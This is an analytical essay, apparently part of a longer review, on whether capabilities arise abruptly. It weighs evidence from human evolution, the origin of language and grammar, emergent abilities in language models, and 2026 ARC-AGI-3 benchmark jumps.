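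A single discovery can still move the earliest known date of an invention back by hundreds of thousands of years. In December 2025 archaeologists led by the British Museum reported that people had made fire at Barnham, in eastern England, about 400,000 years ago. The oldest previously known evidence of fire-making was about 50,000 years old. An apparent burst of invention may therefore be partly due to more evidence surviving from that period, and gaps in the record could also hide a real burst.

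### What evolution selected for

Christiano thinks that human evolution reveals little about intelligence, because natural selection selected for something else. A chimpanzee's survival hardly depends on designing tools or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at both could go unused for millions of years. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by teaching the next generation, although their group gains enormously. Once circumstances changed and selection began to favor these abilities, they could improve quickly. He says AI developers will select for usefulness all along, so it should rise more smoothly.

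This explanation also limits how far the human case should change anyone's mind. Let q be the chance that a shift in selection would have produced a sudden rise even if intelligence had no threshold. Even if a threshold would have made the rise certain, seeing it multiplies the odds of a threshold by at most 1/q. Someone who starts out giving a threshold a 20% chance should end at no more than 50% if q is one in four, and no more than 83% if q is one in twenty. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about q. Yudkowsky distrusts theories that explain away the few contrary cases we have, and he denies that evolution selected for generality in humans either. In his view, selection for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals happened to produce brains that could also build nuclear plants.

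Yudkowsky is right that nothing selected our ancestors for nuclear physics, and this is the hardest fact for Christiano to accommodate. But comparing humans with chimpanzees exaggerates the leap, since chimpanzees are our cousins and our actual predecessors are extinct. *Homo erectus*, which Yudkowsky himself mentions as a "slightly worse human", had a brain between a chimpanzee's and ours in size, made hand axes and spread from Africa to East Asia. So intermediate versions existed and were moderately successful, although they had far less than a tenth of our present impact.

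The blog post *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* defends the analogy differently. Evolution moves in small steps, much as gradient descent does. If small steps produced a rapid rise, some small changes in design must bring large changes in ability, whatever evolution was selecting for. The post calls this weak evidence for sudden progress. A commenter replied that evolution may have started selecting for intelligence very late, after which progress was fast but continuous. Fossils support the commenter's view for brain size, which grew for three million years, but they can't settle the question for reasoning.

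In one respect, Christiano's explanation makes a sudden change within a training run more likely. He notes that training often begins to reward a skill partway through, as it did with the induction head's attention layers, although the field as a whole doesn't change its aims in this way.

### Whether other animals were close to culture

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, tests Christiano's explanation by asking why chimpanzees never developed advanced culture. He assigns 45% probability to the answer that evolution didn't select for it directly. Language is no use to a lone speaker, and listeners may be deceived or may never reciprocate. Ngo objects that other cooperative behaviour has overcome the same obstacles, probably by starting among relatives. He still rates this answer highly because he can imagine breeders giving chimpanzees useful cultural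 skills within a few thousand years.

He gives 40% to the possibility that culture isn't worth much to an animal without near-human memory and social skills. One reason is that a modest improvement in copying can make culture far more valuable. If each learner gets a skill right 90% of the time, the skill passes through nine learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through 19, and at 99% through 99. He gives the remaining 15% to the idea that cultural skills are too complex to evolve without other abilities already in place.

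The same arithmetic may apply to the stone tools. If a toolmaker has to copy every step correctly, and copies each with 90% accuracy, the longest sequence that comes out right at least half the time has six steps. With 95% accuracy, it has 13. Better copying could have doubled the complexity of tools without any new kind of reasoning. The rise is steep but continuous, and simple skills would spread long before difficult ones.

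Ngo's answer can also support either side. If small changes would have given chimpanzees culture, evolution overlooked an easy improvement, as Christiano says. But that would also fit Yudkowsky's claim that some small changes have large effects. Which side it supports depends on whether someone deliberately selecting for culture would have passed through useful intermediate stages, and nobody has run that experiment.

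Developers could also overlook simple but powerful improvements. Ngo recalls that AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert criticized them in *Perceptrons*, and he gives only a 30% chance that people will keep pursuing every such improvement. If available computation grows in the meantime, an overlooked idea may have a larger effect when someone tries it. Developers may also be unable to specify what they want. They might instead train a system on whatever is easy to measure and hope that its skills carry over, in which case general ability would arise as a side effect, as it did in evolution.

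This last point is a serious objection to Christiano. Ngo counters that an animal has to manage every part of its life by itself, whereas people can fill the gaps in an incomplete AI, so such an AI can be valuable early. Ngo ended up only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

### Passing knowledge on

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) attributes the jump in human abilities to accumulated culture rather than to individual brains. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans pass some of what they learn on to others. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one update per generation. Even if culture kept only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

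The figures are guesses, and they treat one brain update as equal to one generation of natural selection. But the conclusion hardly depends on them, because culture would still move about a hundred times as fast even if it kept only one part in ten million.

Pope concludes that AI training has no comparable reserve to release. Developers put most of their computation into training one large model, instead of training millions of small ones and deleting them. They usually start each new model from scratch, but each is much larger than the last. If every model used four times the computation of its predecessor, reusing the computation spent on all earlier models would add only a third to the newest one's total. Pope still thinks AI could improve very fast, either by doing AI research or by seeking out its own training data. He expects those routes to be less abrupt than the human case and to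 allow experiments along the way.

Pope also says that the abilities of individual brains rose smoothly as brains grew. That is plausible, given the fossils, but he cites no measurements of ancient reasoning, and none exist. If he is right, human history resembles hidden progress in a network, because brains improved for a long time with little visible result until culture made the effects of that improvement visible.

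Byrnes replies that passing ideas on is only one of his three ingredients, and that another, the judgement to pick out good ideas, won't come from data alone. Some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, because they know which experiments to run and what the results mean. So counting an AI's new datasets would be a poor way to track how far it had gone beyond human knowledge.

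Byrnes nonetheless agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model for AI training. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he compares the genome to the code that programmers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to a training run. He imagines a designer who finished the human brain 100,000 years ago, left, and came back today. She would be astonished, although the design hadn't changed, and Byrnes expects she would be even more astonished after another 100,000 years. So he rejects Pope's view that the jump was the one-time removal of a bottleneck.

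The example is better evidence for large effects than for fast ones. If people 100,000 years ago already had all three ingredients, they still took about 90,000 years to start farming. Growth evidently depended on other things too, such as the number of people and how well they could keep records. An AI might go through the same stages much faster. At the 10,000-fold speed that Yudkowsky imagines for some of its thinking, 100,000 years of thought would take ten years, though physical experiments wouldn't speed up as much.

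### What one case shows about a compact core

Human evolution gives some support to the idea that the last addition to general reasoning was compact. Our lineage split from that of chimpanzees only six or seven million years ago, which is too little time for natural selection to build an elaborate new design. But this doesn't show that general reasoning as a whole is compact, because the ape brain already had perception, memory, planning and a good deal of social skill. The final change could have been like the last term of a staircase function, short and extremely valuable but useless without the earlier terms.

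Evolution's progress towards that point seems to have been useful at each stage. An adult human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so larger brains are unlikely to have spread through one population after another for three million years unless they were useful. The benefit may have come from something other than general reasoning, such as keeping track of a larger social group, which Ngo cites as a leading explanation of brain growth. That would match Lenski and colleagues' digital organisms, whose hardest function reused machinery from simpler ones.

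The record is too coarse to rule out an abrupt final step in reasoning. If we scale the three million years down to a 100-day training run, the surge in stone-tool complexity fills the last 20 days, and the brain takes about two days to develop its modern rounded shape. A change that took 10,000 years would last eight hours on this scale, and it could fall entirely between two dated sites in the real record.

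Evolution also provides only one example, and it isn't a random one, because any species that asks how reasoning arose must belong to a lineage in which it did, however unlikely that was. The human case therefore shows that blind search can find general reasoning, but not how often it would or whether it would usually take the same route. People who think the final step was abrupt usually think that step was language.

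## Whether human language arose in one step

Linguists who think language appeared abruptly argue much as Soares and Ruthenis do about general reasoning. They hold that grammar rests on one very simple operation, that nobody could have had half of it, and so that it must have arrived all at once. Other linguists and biologists have disputed this since at least 1990.

### How Merge builds a sentence

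The operation is called Merge. It joins two elements into a set, and it can then join that set to something else. Noam Chomsky, whose theories have shaped the study of grammar since the 1950s, made it the basis of his account of syntax in the 1990s. "Emma bought the book" takes three steps:

1. Join "the" and "book" to get {the, book}.
2. Join "bought" to the result to get {bought, {the, book}}.
3. Join "Emma" to that to get {Emma, {bought, {the, book}}}.

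Two more steps give "Tom thinks Emma bought the book". Since the output can always go back in, there is no longest sentence.

A sentence's meaning depends on how its words are grouped as well as on the words themselves. In "Emma saw the pirate with binoculars", Emma has the binoculars if "with binoculars" joins the set for "saw the pirate", and the pirate has them if the phrase joins "pirate". Merge can also join a set to something already inside it, which linguists call internal Merge, while joining two separate items is external Merge. For example, joining "what" to {Emma, {bought, what}} gives {what, {Emma, {bought, what}}}. Speakers pronounce only the outer copy and say "what Emma bought".

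A tiny rule therefore produces a great deal. Merge can group ten different words, each used once, in more than 34 million ways.

### The case for a single change

In *The Faculty of Language*, Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002) distinguished a broad language faculty from a narrow one. The broad faculty includes the systems for perceiving and producing speech, the concepts that words express, and recursion, the ability of a procedure to apply to its own output. The narrow faculty is whatever belongs to human language alone, and they hypothesized that it contains only recursion. This hypothesis leaves open how quickly language arose.

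Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick suggested in *Why Only Us* (2016) that a single mutation slightly rewired one person's brain, giving that person Merge. They could not see how else it might have happened, because "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield". Richard Dawkins, a biologist known for defending gradual evolution, also called recursion all-or-nothing and thought a single large mutation "not totally implausible".

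Berwick and Chomsky also argued that there was too little time for Merge to evolve through a long series of mutations, because they placed its origin between the appearance of modern humans and their departure from Africa. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (2014), which they wrote with Bolhuis and Tattersall, had already argued that Merge explains why language is so recent and so stable.

On their account, language first helped people to think, and communication came later. This assumption avoids the problem that a mutation for conversation would not have helped the first person who had it, because nobody else could have conversed with them.

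### Simpler grammars that people could use

In *Natural language and natural selection*, Pinker and Bloom (1990) argued that several objections to the idea that grammar evolved by natural selection relied on mistaken assumptions. Critics had said that grammar could have no intermediate forms, gave no advantage, showed no genetic variation, and would have needed more time and more of the genome than was available.

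Jackendoff and Pinker (2005) argued against the idea that recursion alone made language possible. People also use recursion in vision, as when they see a building as floors, each floor as windows and each window as panes. If recursion already existed in vision, its appearance alone can't have given humans language. But a single change might still have made this older ability available to grammar.

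Many of Chomsky's followers analyse a sentence such as "Deer will eat fish" as a stack of layers. The innermost layer contains only "eat" and "fish", and doesn't specify whether the fish is eating or being eaten. The next layer adds the deer as the eater, and a further layer adds "will". In *A Gradualist Scenario for Language Evolution* (2016), Ljiljana Progovac, a linguist at Wayne State University, used these layers to infer the intermediate forms of language. She proposed that if one layer can exist without a second, but the second can't exist without the first, then the first evolved earlier. The earliest grammar would then have combined one verb-like word with one noun-like word, with no tense and no difference between subject and object.

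Compounds of this kind survive in English. A turntable is a table that turns, but a turncoat is a person who turns his coat, and the grammar doesn't distinguish the two. Whole sentences can be ambiguous in the same way. In Tongan, the same sentence can mean "Mary calls" or "Mary is called", and adding "John" as the caller removes the ambiguity.

The order in which linguists assemble a sentence is weak evidence about the order in which abilities evolved. Builders lay foundations before they add a roof, but people probably had roofs of branches long before they had foundations. Compounds like "turncoat" show that a two-word grammar would be useful, which is enough to refute the claim that a partial grammar would be worthless. But they don't show that anyone ever had only a two-word grammar, because the people who make these compounds also have full grammar.

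In *Survival of the wittiest (not friendliest)* (2026), Progovac suggests that early speakers used the first grammar, which consisted of short, vivid combinations, to joke, insult and outwit one another, and that the best speakers gained status and mates. She cites societies on several continents where people expect leaders to speak well. But all these societies have complete languages, so they are weak evidence about a time when nobody did. In an earlier exchange, Fitch, Hauser and Chomsky complained that the field relied too much on "adaptive storytelling". That criticism applies better to this part of Progovac's work than to her grammatical analysis.

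### What half of Merge could be

The best-known criticism of the single-step argument grants that Merge is simple. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Merge is simple as a description of what speakers compute, but that is little evidence of how many changes to genes and neurons made the computation possible. By the same reasoning as the single-step argument, one could ask what half-counting or half-walking on two legs would be and conclude that each came from one mutation. Adding on a clock face is also a one-line rule, yet the network that Nanda and colleagues studied took thousands of training steps to form a circuit for it.

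Martins and Boeckx also suggested, as an example of a two-step sequence, that external Merge came first and allowed nested links between words, and that internal Merge came later and allowed crossing ones. In "the cat the dog chased escaped", the link between "dog" and "chased" sits inside the link between "cat" and "escaped". In some Swiss German sentences such links cross, and a machine needs more memory to keep track of them.

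Berwick and Chomsky (2019) answered this example well in *All or nothing*. The ranking of grammars by memory applies to rules for strings of symbols in a fixed order, whereas Merge builds sets that have no order. Internal Merge also produces nested links in ordinary questions such as "where are you going". They added that external and internal Merge are each more complicated than Merge, because each is Merge plus a restriction on what it may join.

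But they agreed that it is a fallacy to infer the number of evolutionary steps from formal simplicity, denied having committed it, and accepted that many steps came before Merge. They still think Merge itself has no parts that could have evolved separately. Their main argument for this is that a single step is the simplest hypothesis.

That support is weak, because a restriction can make an operation longer to describe but easier to build. A speaker who knew 1,000 words and could only join two at a time, without adding to the result, could make 499,500 pairs. If she could join each pair to one more word, she could make nearly 500 million three-word combinations, though most would mean nothing. The rule "join two things, at most twice" is longer than "join two things", but it needs less memory. Staircase functions are also longer to write down than the matching parities but easier for a network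 to learn.

*Minimalism in the Light of Biology* similarly argues that the word "Merge" covers three separable properties: joining things two at a time, reusing the result, and moving something out from inside it.

Palazzolo (2025), in *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*, defends limited versions of grouping as possible precursors. She points out that the claim of infinite yield describes what people could do with unlimited memory and attention. In practice, most people can understand "the cat the dog chased escaped" but not "the cat the dog the man owned chased escaped". Sceptics who note that animals combine only a few signals are therefore comparing what animals do with what humans could do in principle.

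Palazzolo also finds signs of limited grouping in other species. Chimpanzees fishing for termites skip unnecessary steps and can stop to change tools and then resume, which suggests that they keep the overall goal in mind while they deal with its parts. But Kanzi, a bonobo who understood a good deal of spoken English, struggled with requests like "Fetch the tomato and the oil", which require treating two nouns as one unit. Palazzolo warns that there are few such studies. The existing ones make an intermediate stage plausible but don't show that our ancestors went through it.

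### One large mutation or several small ones

de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested the argument from time. They accepted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions, including a window of about 100,000 years and a breeding population of at most about 15,000, and asked whether one large mutation was really more likely than several small ones.

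Biologists measure a mutation's advantage by a number s. A person with the mutation leaves 1 + s times as many offspring, on average, as a person without it. Even a helpful mutation usually disappears, because it starts as a single copy and its first carriers may by chance leave no children who inherit it.

Suppose each copy leaves a random number of copies in the next generation, following a Poisson distribution with an average of 1 + s. Let p be the chance that the line never dies out. It dies out only if the lines of all those copies die out, so

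1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p).

When s and p are small, the right side is close to 1 − (1 + s)p + p²/2. Cancelling terms leaves sp ≈ p²/2, so p ≈ 2s. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore spreads about 2% of the time.

When a mutation's selective advantage s is small, the probability p that it spreads through a population is about 2s. This approximation fails for large advantages, since p can't exceed 1. To estimate the sizes of the mutations that spread, de Boer and colleagues used the formula 1 − e^(−2s), which is close to 2s when s is small.

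They also needed to know how often mutations of each size occur. A theory by the biologist Allen Orr implies that in a species that is already well adapted, the advantages of helpful mutations follow an exponential distribution, so large ones are extremely rare. The few available data come from viruses and suggest an average advantage of between 1/53 and 1/37. De Boer and colleagues used 1/30 to avoid a bias against large mutations. Their figures imply the following:

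| Advantage s | Share of helpful mutations at least this large | Chance that a mutation of this size spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 0.01% | 45% |
| 1 | 1 in 10 trillion | 86% |

A mutation that doubled its carriers' number of offspring would probably spread, but it would almost never occur. De Boer and colleagues then simulated a population of 1,500 that accumulated random improvements until their total advantage reached 1. In almost every run, at least one step had an advantage between 0.1 and 0.4. Mutations that spread in this model have an average advantage of about 0.065, so reaching a total of 1 takes about 16 of them. Several can spread at the same time, so a short window doesn't rule out this many steps.

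The result depends heavily on how large a benefit Merge gave. If the advantage was only 0.1, nearly one in five of the mutations that spread would be large enough to supply it alone, and such a mutation could take over a population of 15,000 in roughly 200 generations, or five to six thousand years. The model is therefore much stronger evidence against one enormous mutation than against one moderately useful one. The result also depends on the virus data. If the average advantage were 1/10, the share of helpful mutations that at least double the number of offspring would rise from 1 in 10 trillion to about 1 in 22,000.

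De Boer and colleagues assume that small improvements add up. If half of Merge were useless, the first few mutations would bring no benefit and selection would not favour them, just as a partly correct code doesn't open a padlock. So the model refutes the claim that several steps would have taken too long, but it can't show that the steps were useful. That depends on the kind of evidence Progovac and Palazzolo present.

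The model weakens the case that language arose in one step for communication. De Boer and colleagues found that a mutation is much less likely to spread if it helps only when other people have it. A two-word grammar might have less of this problem, because listeners who knew both words could often guess the meaning.

### When people had language

In *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) estimated the latest date by which people must have had the capacity for language. They combined 15 genetic studies of the earliest known division among living populations, when the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa separated from other humans, and dated it to about 135,000 years ago. Every population on both sides has language, and all languages are built in similar ways, so the capacity probably existed before the division.

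The 15 studies fit poorly with the date of about 80,000 years ago that supporters of Merge have often preferred, since only two give a range that includes it. A later mutation could still have reached everyone, but only by spreading through interbreeding between populations that had already separated.

The date is also a problem for some gradual accounts. *From Physical Aggression to Verbal Behavior* proposes that grammars suited mainly to swearing and insult lasted from about 200,000 to 50,000 years ago, and that complex language came afterwards. If so, separate populations must have developed complex grammar independently or learned it from each other. Progovac accepts something like this in her 2016 paper. She argues that nested syntax arose several times, based partly on how much languages differ in distinguishing who did what to whom. Repeated invention would suggest that the step from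 two-word to full grammar was fairly easy, perhaps possible through cultural change alone, and would be hard to reconcile with one extraordinary mutation.

Knowing the date by which the capacity must have existed doesn't show how long it took to develop. *Musical capacity was present in Homo sapiens 135 thousand years ago* (Bellmann, Witt and Hoeschele, 2026) applies the same reasoning to music, which all human populations also share. Miyagawa and colleagues point out that engraved pigments, shell ornaments and other symbolic objects became routine only about 100,000 years ago. They think language triggered this change, but the previous section gave other possible explanations for such bursts of invention.

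Genetic evidence once seemed to support a recent, simple origin of language. Mutations in the gene FOXP2 cause speech and language disorders, and in 2002 researchers thought the human version was unique to our species. In 2007, other researchers found that Neanderthals had it too. According to Progovac, Chomsky moved his estimate of when language began from a little over 50,000 years ago to as much as 200,000.

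Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, looked for language-related changes across the genome. In 350 children, variants in a set of regions that had changed rapidly helped to predict how well a child could repeat spoken sentences. These regions make up less than 0.1% of the genome, but adding them to the analysis raised the share of differences between children that it explained from 3.7% to 7.7%. The regions had no clear link to nonverbal intelligence. Their rapid change came after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, about 6 million years ago, but before the split from Neanderthals, about 600,000 years ago. Larger samples gave similar results, though some of the effects were small.

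This answers the old objection that language ability shows no genetic variation, and suggests that many small changes contributed long before modern humans existed. It is weaker evidence about Merge, because a mutation that everyone carries can't explain why some children repeat sentences better than others. Berwick and Chomsky could count these changes among the many steps they agree came before Merge. *The emergence of genetic variants linked to brain and cognitive traits* likewise places such variants in two long periods, one before and one after about 300,000 years ago, rather than in a single burst.

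### Old parts and a new connection

Many researchers now treat language as a combination of abilities with separate histories. Arnon, Carmel and colleagues (2025), in *What enables human language?*, argue that several abilities had to come together and that biology and culture both shaped them. On this view, language has no single starting date, because its parts arose at different times.

A reply, *Cross-modular integration and the missing mechanism in biocultural accounts of language*, objects that a list of parts doesn't explain how they came to work together. Songbirds learn sounds, chimpanzees organize their actions towards goals, and many social animals keep track of one another, but only humans combine all these abilities to discuss absent things and follow a long story.

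The objection allows that the last step was sudden even if the parts evolved gradually. Merge could have arisen through a small change that let an older ability to group things work on words, much as a small change produced the hardest function in Lenski and colleagues' digital organisms. Casten and colleagues' method can date changes in the parts, but it would not show when they began to work together.

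## Jumps within a training run and jumps between model releases

Developers could test an AI's checkpoints from every stage of training to find out whether the last step in its reasoning was abrupt, which nobody can do for our ancestors. But most public evidence of sudden gains comes from finished models that differ in size or release date.

A sharp rise along one of these axes is weak evidence about the others. For example, if every model improves steadily during training but only the largest improves enough to pass an exam, comparing exam results across model sizes will show a jump even though no training run had one.

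A checkpoint from a long run also cannot stand in for a model with a smaller training budget. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens with checkpoints that had seen the same amount of text during a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints consistently did worse. A likely reason is that developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of a run, and a checkpoint from the middle has not reached that stage.

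### Abilities that appear at a certain size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and collects dozens of examples. The smaller versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, but the 13-billion-weight version did far better than chance. Google's LaMDA made the same jump at 68 billion weights, with about five times as much training computation. The threshold therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and the paper notes that better training data could lower it.

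Another of their cases is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did little better than chance even with 175 billion weights, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. PaLM, a later Google model, did well at 540 billion weights without a major change in design. Wei and colleagues concluded that we can't predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

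The models on their graphs were far apart in size. Of the four GPT-3 sizes that OpenAI offered to outside users in March 2023, the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. A gradual rise in performance between those two sizes would look like a sudden jump.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and only a perfect result counts. If the model is equally likely to get each step right and its errors are independent, its chance of success is its per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power.

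| Accuracy per step | Error rate per step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 60% |
| 0.975 | 2.5% | 78% |

The error rate halves from each row to the next, but the success rate stays near zero and then rises sharply. With 100 test questions, a model at 0.6 would more likely than not get none right, so it would seem to lack the ability completely.

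Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 and its close relatives on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As the models got larger, accuracy jumped when the whole answer had to match, but scores for the same answers improved smoothly when the researchers counted wrong digits instead. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models beat chance at getting the whole answer right.

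Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on it appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. One checks whether the answer matches exactly, and the other whether the model's top choice on a multiple-choice question is correct. The researchers also produced jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough score.

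A jump in an all-or-nothing score is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model. But the jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole task done, since a computer program with one wrong step in ten may not run at all.

Smooth curves can also be misleading. On six BIG-Bench tasks where scores jumped, Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on the right answer was falling in models that did no better than chance. But on multiple-choice questions, the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers rose together and separated only in models trained with a little over 10²² arithmetic operations or more. The early rise came from larger models making less extreme predictions, so it didn't show that they were getting closer to the right answer.

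The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used to remove the jumps from LaMDA's BIG-Bench results, has a similar problem. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a randomly chosen option averages 1.5, and a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, although neither model's probabilities carry any information about the correct answer. A smooth Brier curve can therefore hide the point at which a model's probabilities start to carry that information.

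### Jumps that survive a change of score

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion weights. On eight of their twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the training loss fell. The other four tests were exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, and on these the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues scored the exam questions by the probability a model gave to the right answer, which is a continuous measure.

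Checkpoints from models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion weights fell on the same curve when their scores were plotted against loss. This suggests that size matters mainly because larger models reach a lower loss. In this case, a threshold in model size does correspond to a threshold within a training run. But scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the ability began to improve there and did not appear all at once.

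Narrower abilities can jump even on a continuous measure. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked how much better the Pythia models predicted a random sequence when it was repeated. The advantage, in the same units as the loss, was 0.022 after 1.07 billion tokens and 9.7 at the next stage examined. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also found simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. These results are strong evidence that some jumps are more than scoring effects, but they come from simple skills or small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats it as an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

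### Luck between training runs

Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they can't tell whether a jump between sizes reflects a threshold or luck. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) instead reports training small transformers hundreds of times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. The networks were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested on 40-digit numbers.

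The same setup could produce a smooth improvement with size or a sudden jump, depending on the seed. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew, while the most common result jumped when the successful group became the larger one. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token.

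Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive model sizes. A laboratory that trains one model at each size has a 54% chance of seeing failure up to some size and success at every larger size. It would report a threshold there, although the chance of success rose by the same amount at each step.

Zhao and colleagues did find one real threshold. As they added layers, successful runs first appeared at three layers, and one-layer networks failed however wide they were. But most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so anyone who trained a single network per size would probably have placed the threshold at too large a size.

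They saw similar behaviour in Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. They reset part of the last layers of the 500-million-weight version in 80 different ways and trained each copy again on news text mixed with 10% exam questions. Some copies scored almost zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored 25% or more. All copies of the 1.5-billion-weight version scored around chance or better. This part of the study resembles real training less closely, because the models had already learned most of what they knew.

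*Logic Before Language* (2026) cites work that found broadly consistent patterns in how language models acquire skills across seeds and model families, so luck doesn't decide everything. Randomness probably matters most when a model is only just large enough to learn a skill.

### What else changes between releases

Successive published models differ in much more than size. For example, Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on exam questions. Du and colleagues attribute this to more training text and better filtering.

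Developers also change how they train models. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which learn through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to work through problems at length before answering. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index. On this index, the best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year, and the best reasoning models have gained about 14.

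On Epoch AI's trend lines, reasoning models started about 4.7 points above non-reasoning models, or roughly nine months of progress at the earlier rate. This is a small jump by AI Impacts' measure, since its chess example was worth more than five years. The lasting change was that scores rose faster afterward.

Models also differ in how much computation they use to answer. In December 2024 François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the first of them (reproduced in Willison, 2024). A version that used 172 times as much computation scored 87.5%. These scores were a leap compared with those of OpenAI's GPT models, which had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%. But o3 was trained in a new way and used much more computation for each answer, and it had also trained on the test's public examples.

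Models may also have new tools, such as the ability to run code, and new software that manages their memory. Finally, a release makes months of unpublished progress public in one day. If a company's models improve steadily by 14 index points a year and it publishes one every four months, each release scores almost five points higher than the last.

### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 shows that jumps between model releases can be large and hard to interpret. A system has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. When the benchmark launched in March, Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game and that the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

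The table compares models' ARC-AGI-3 scores with their positions on Epoch AI's index. The 30.16% figure is from *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026), and GPT-6 Astra's index score is from *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, September 2026).

| 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 155.0 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 158.7 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 161.6 |
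| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 167 |

The ARC-AGI-3 score rose about 70-fold between May and July, while the index rose by 2.9 points, less than it had between March and May. Epoch AI's index trend, fitted to earlier models, predicted 165.3 for 3 September (90% range 162.0 to 170.8), so GPT-6 Astra was close to the trend.

After launch, ARC Prize changed the human baseline used in scoring from the second-best player to the median player. The old baseline let one player's luck count for too much, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The change makes the launch figure slightly uncertain, but it can't account for a rise to 62.7%.

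The software around a model, often called a harness, made a larger difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of two settings on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released in July. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other condensed long conversations to fit in its memory. In one game, no leading model got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with both settings enabled.

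GPT-6 Astra's scores had an even larger gap on a single day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with its standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. With the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the model did. Anyone who compared only the headline scores could mistake a change of settings for a change in the model.

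The scoring also makes jumps likely. ARC Prize found a nearly binary pattern, in which a model that has understood a game usually plays it about as efficiently as a person, rather than using many more actions, as ARC Prize had expected. A small improvement in understanding can therefore raise a game's score from almost zero to nearly full marks.

ARC-AGI-3 resembles the test suggested by Thane Ruthenis's example of the forgotten game, because the player has to plan in games it has never seen. He would also expect near-zero scores followed by success at most games if a general planner had formed. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a "step-function change", though it doesn't claim that the model is AGI. But the table compares different companies' finished models, so the results don't show whether the ability formed abruptly during any training run. Better software alone also tripled one model's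 score, so part of the ability was there before the standard test could detect it.

The steady index is good evidence that no model released in this period suddenly improved at most things. It is much weaker evidence that no model suddenly gained an ability that matters for a few benchmarks, because the index combines so many.

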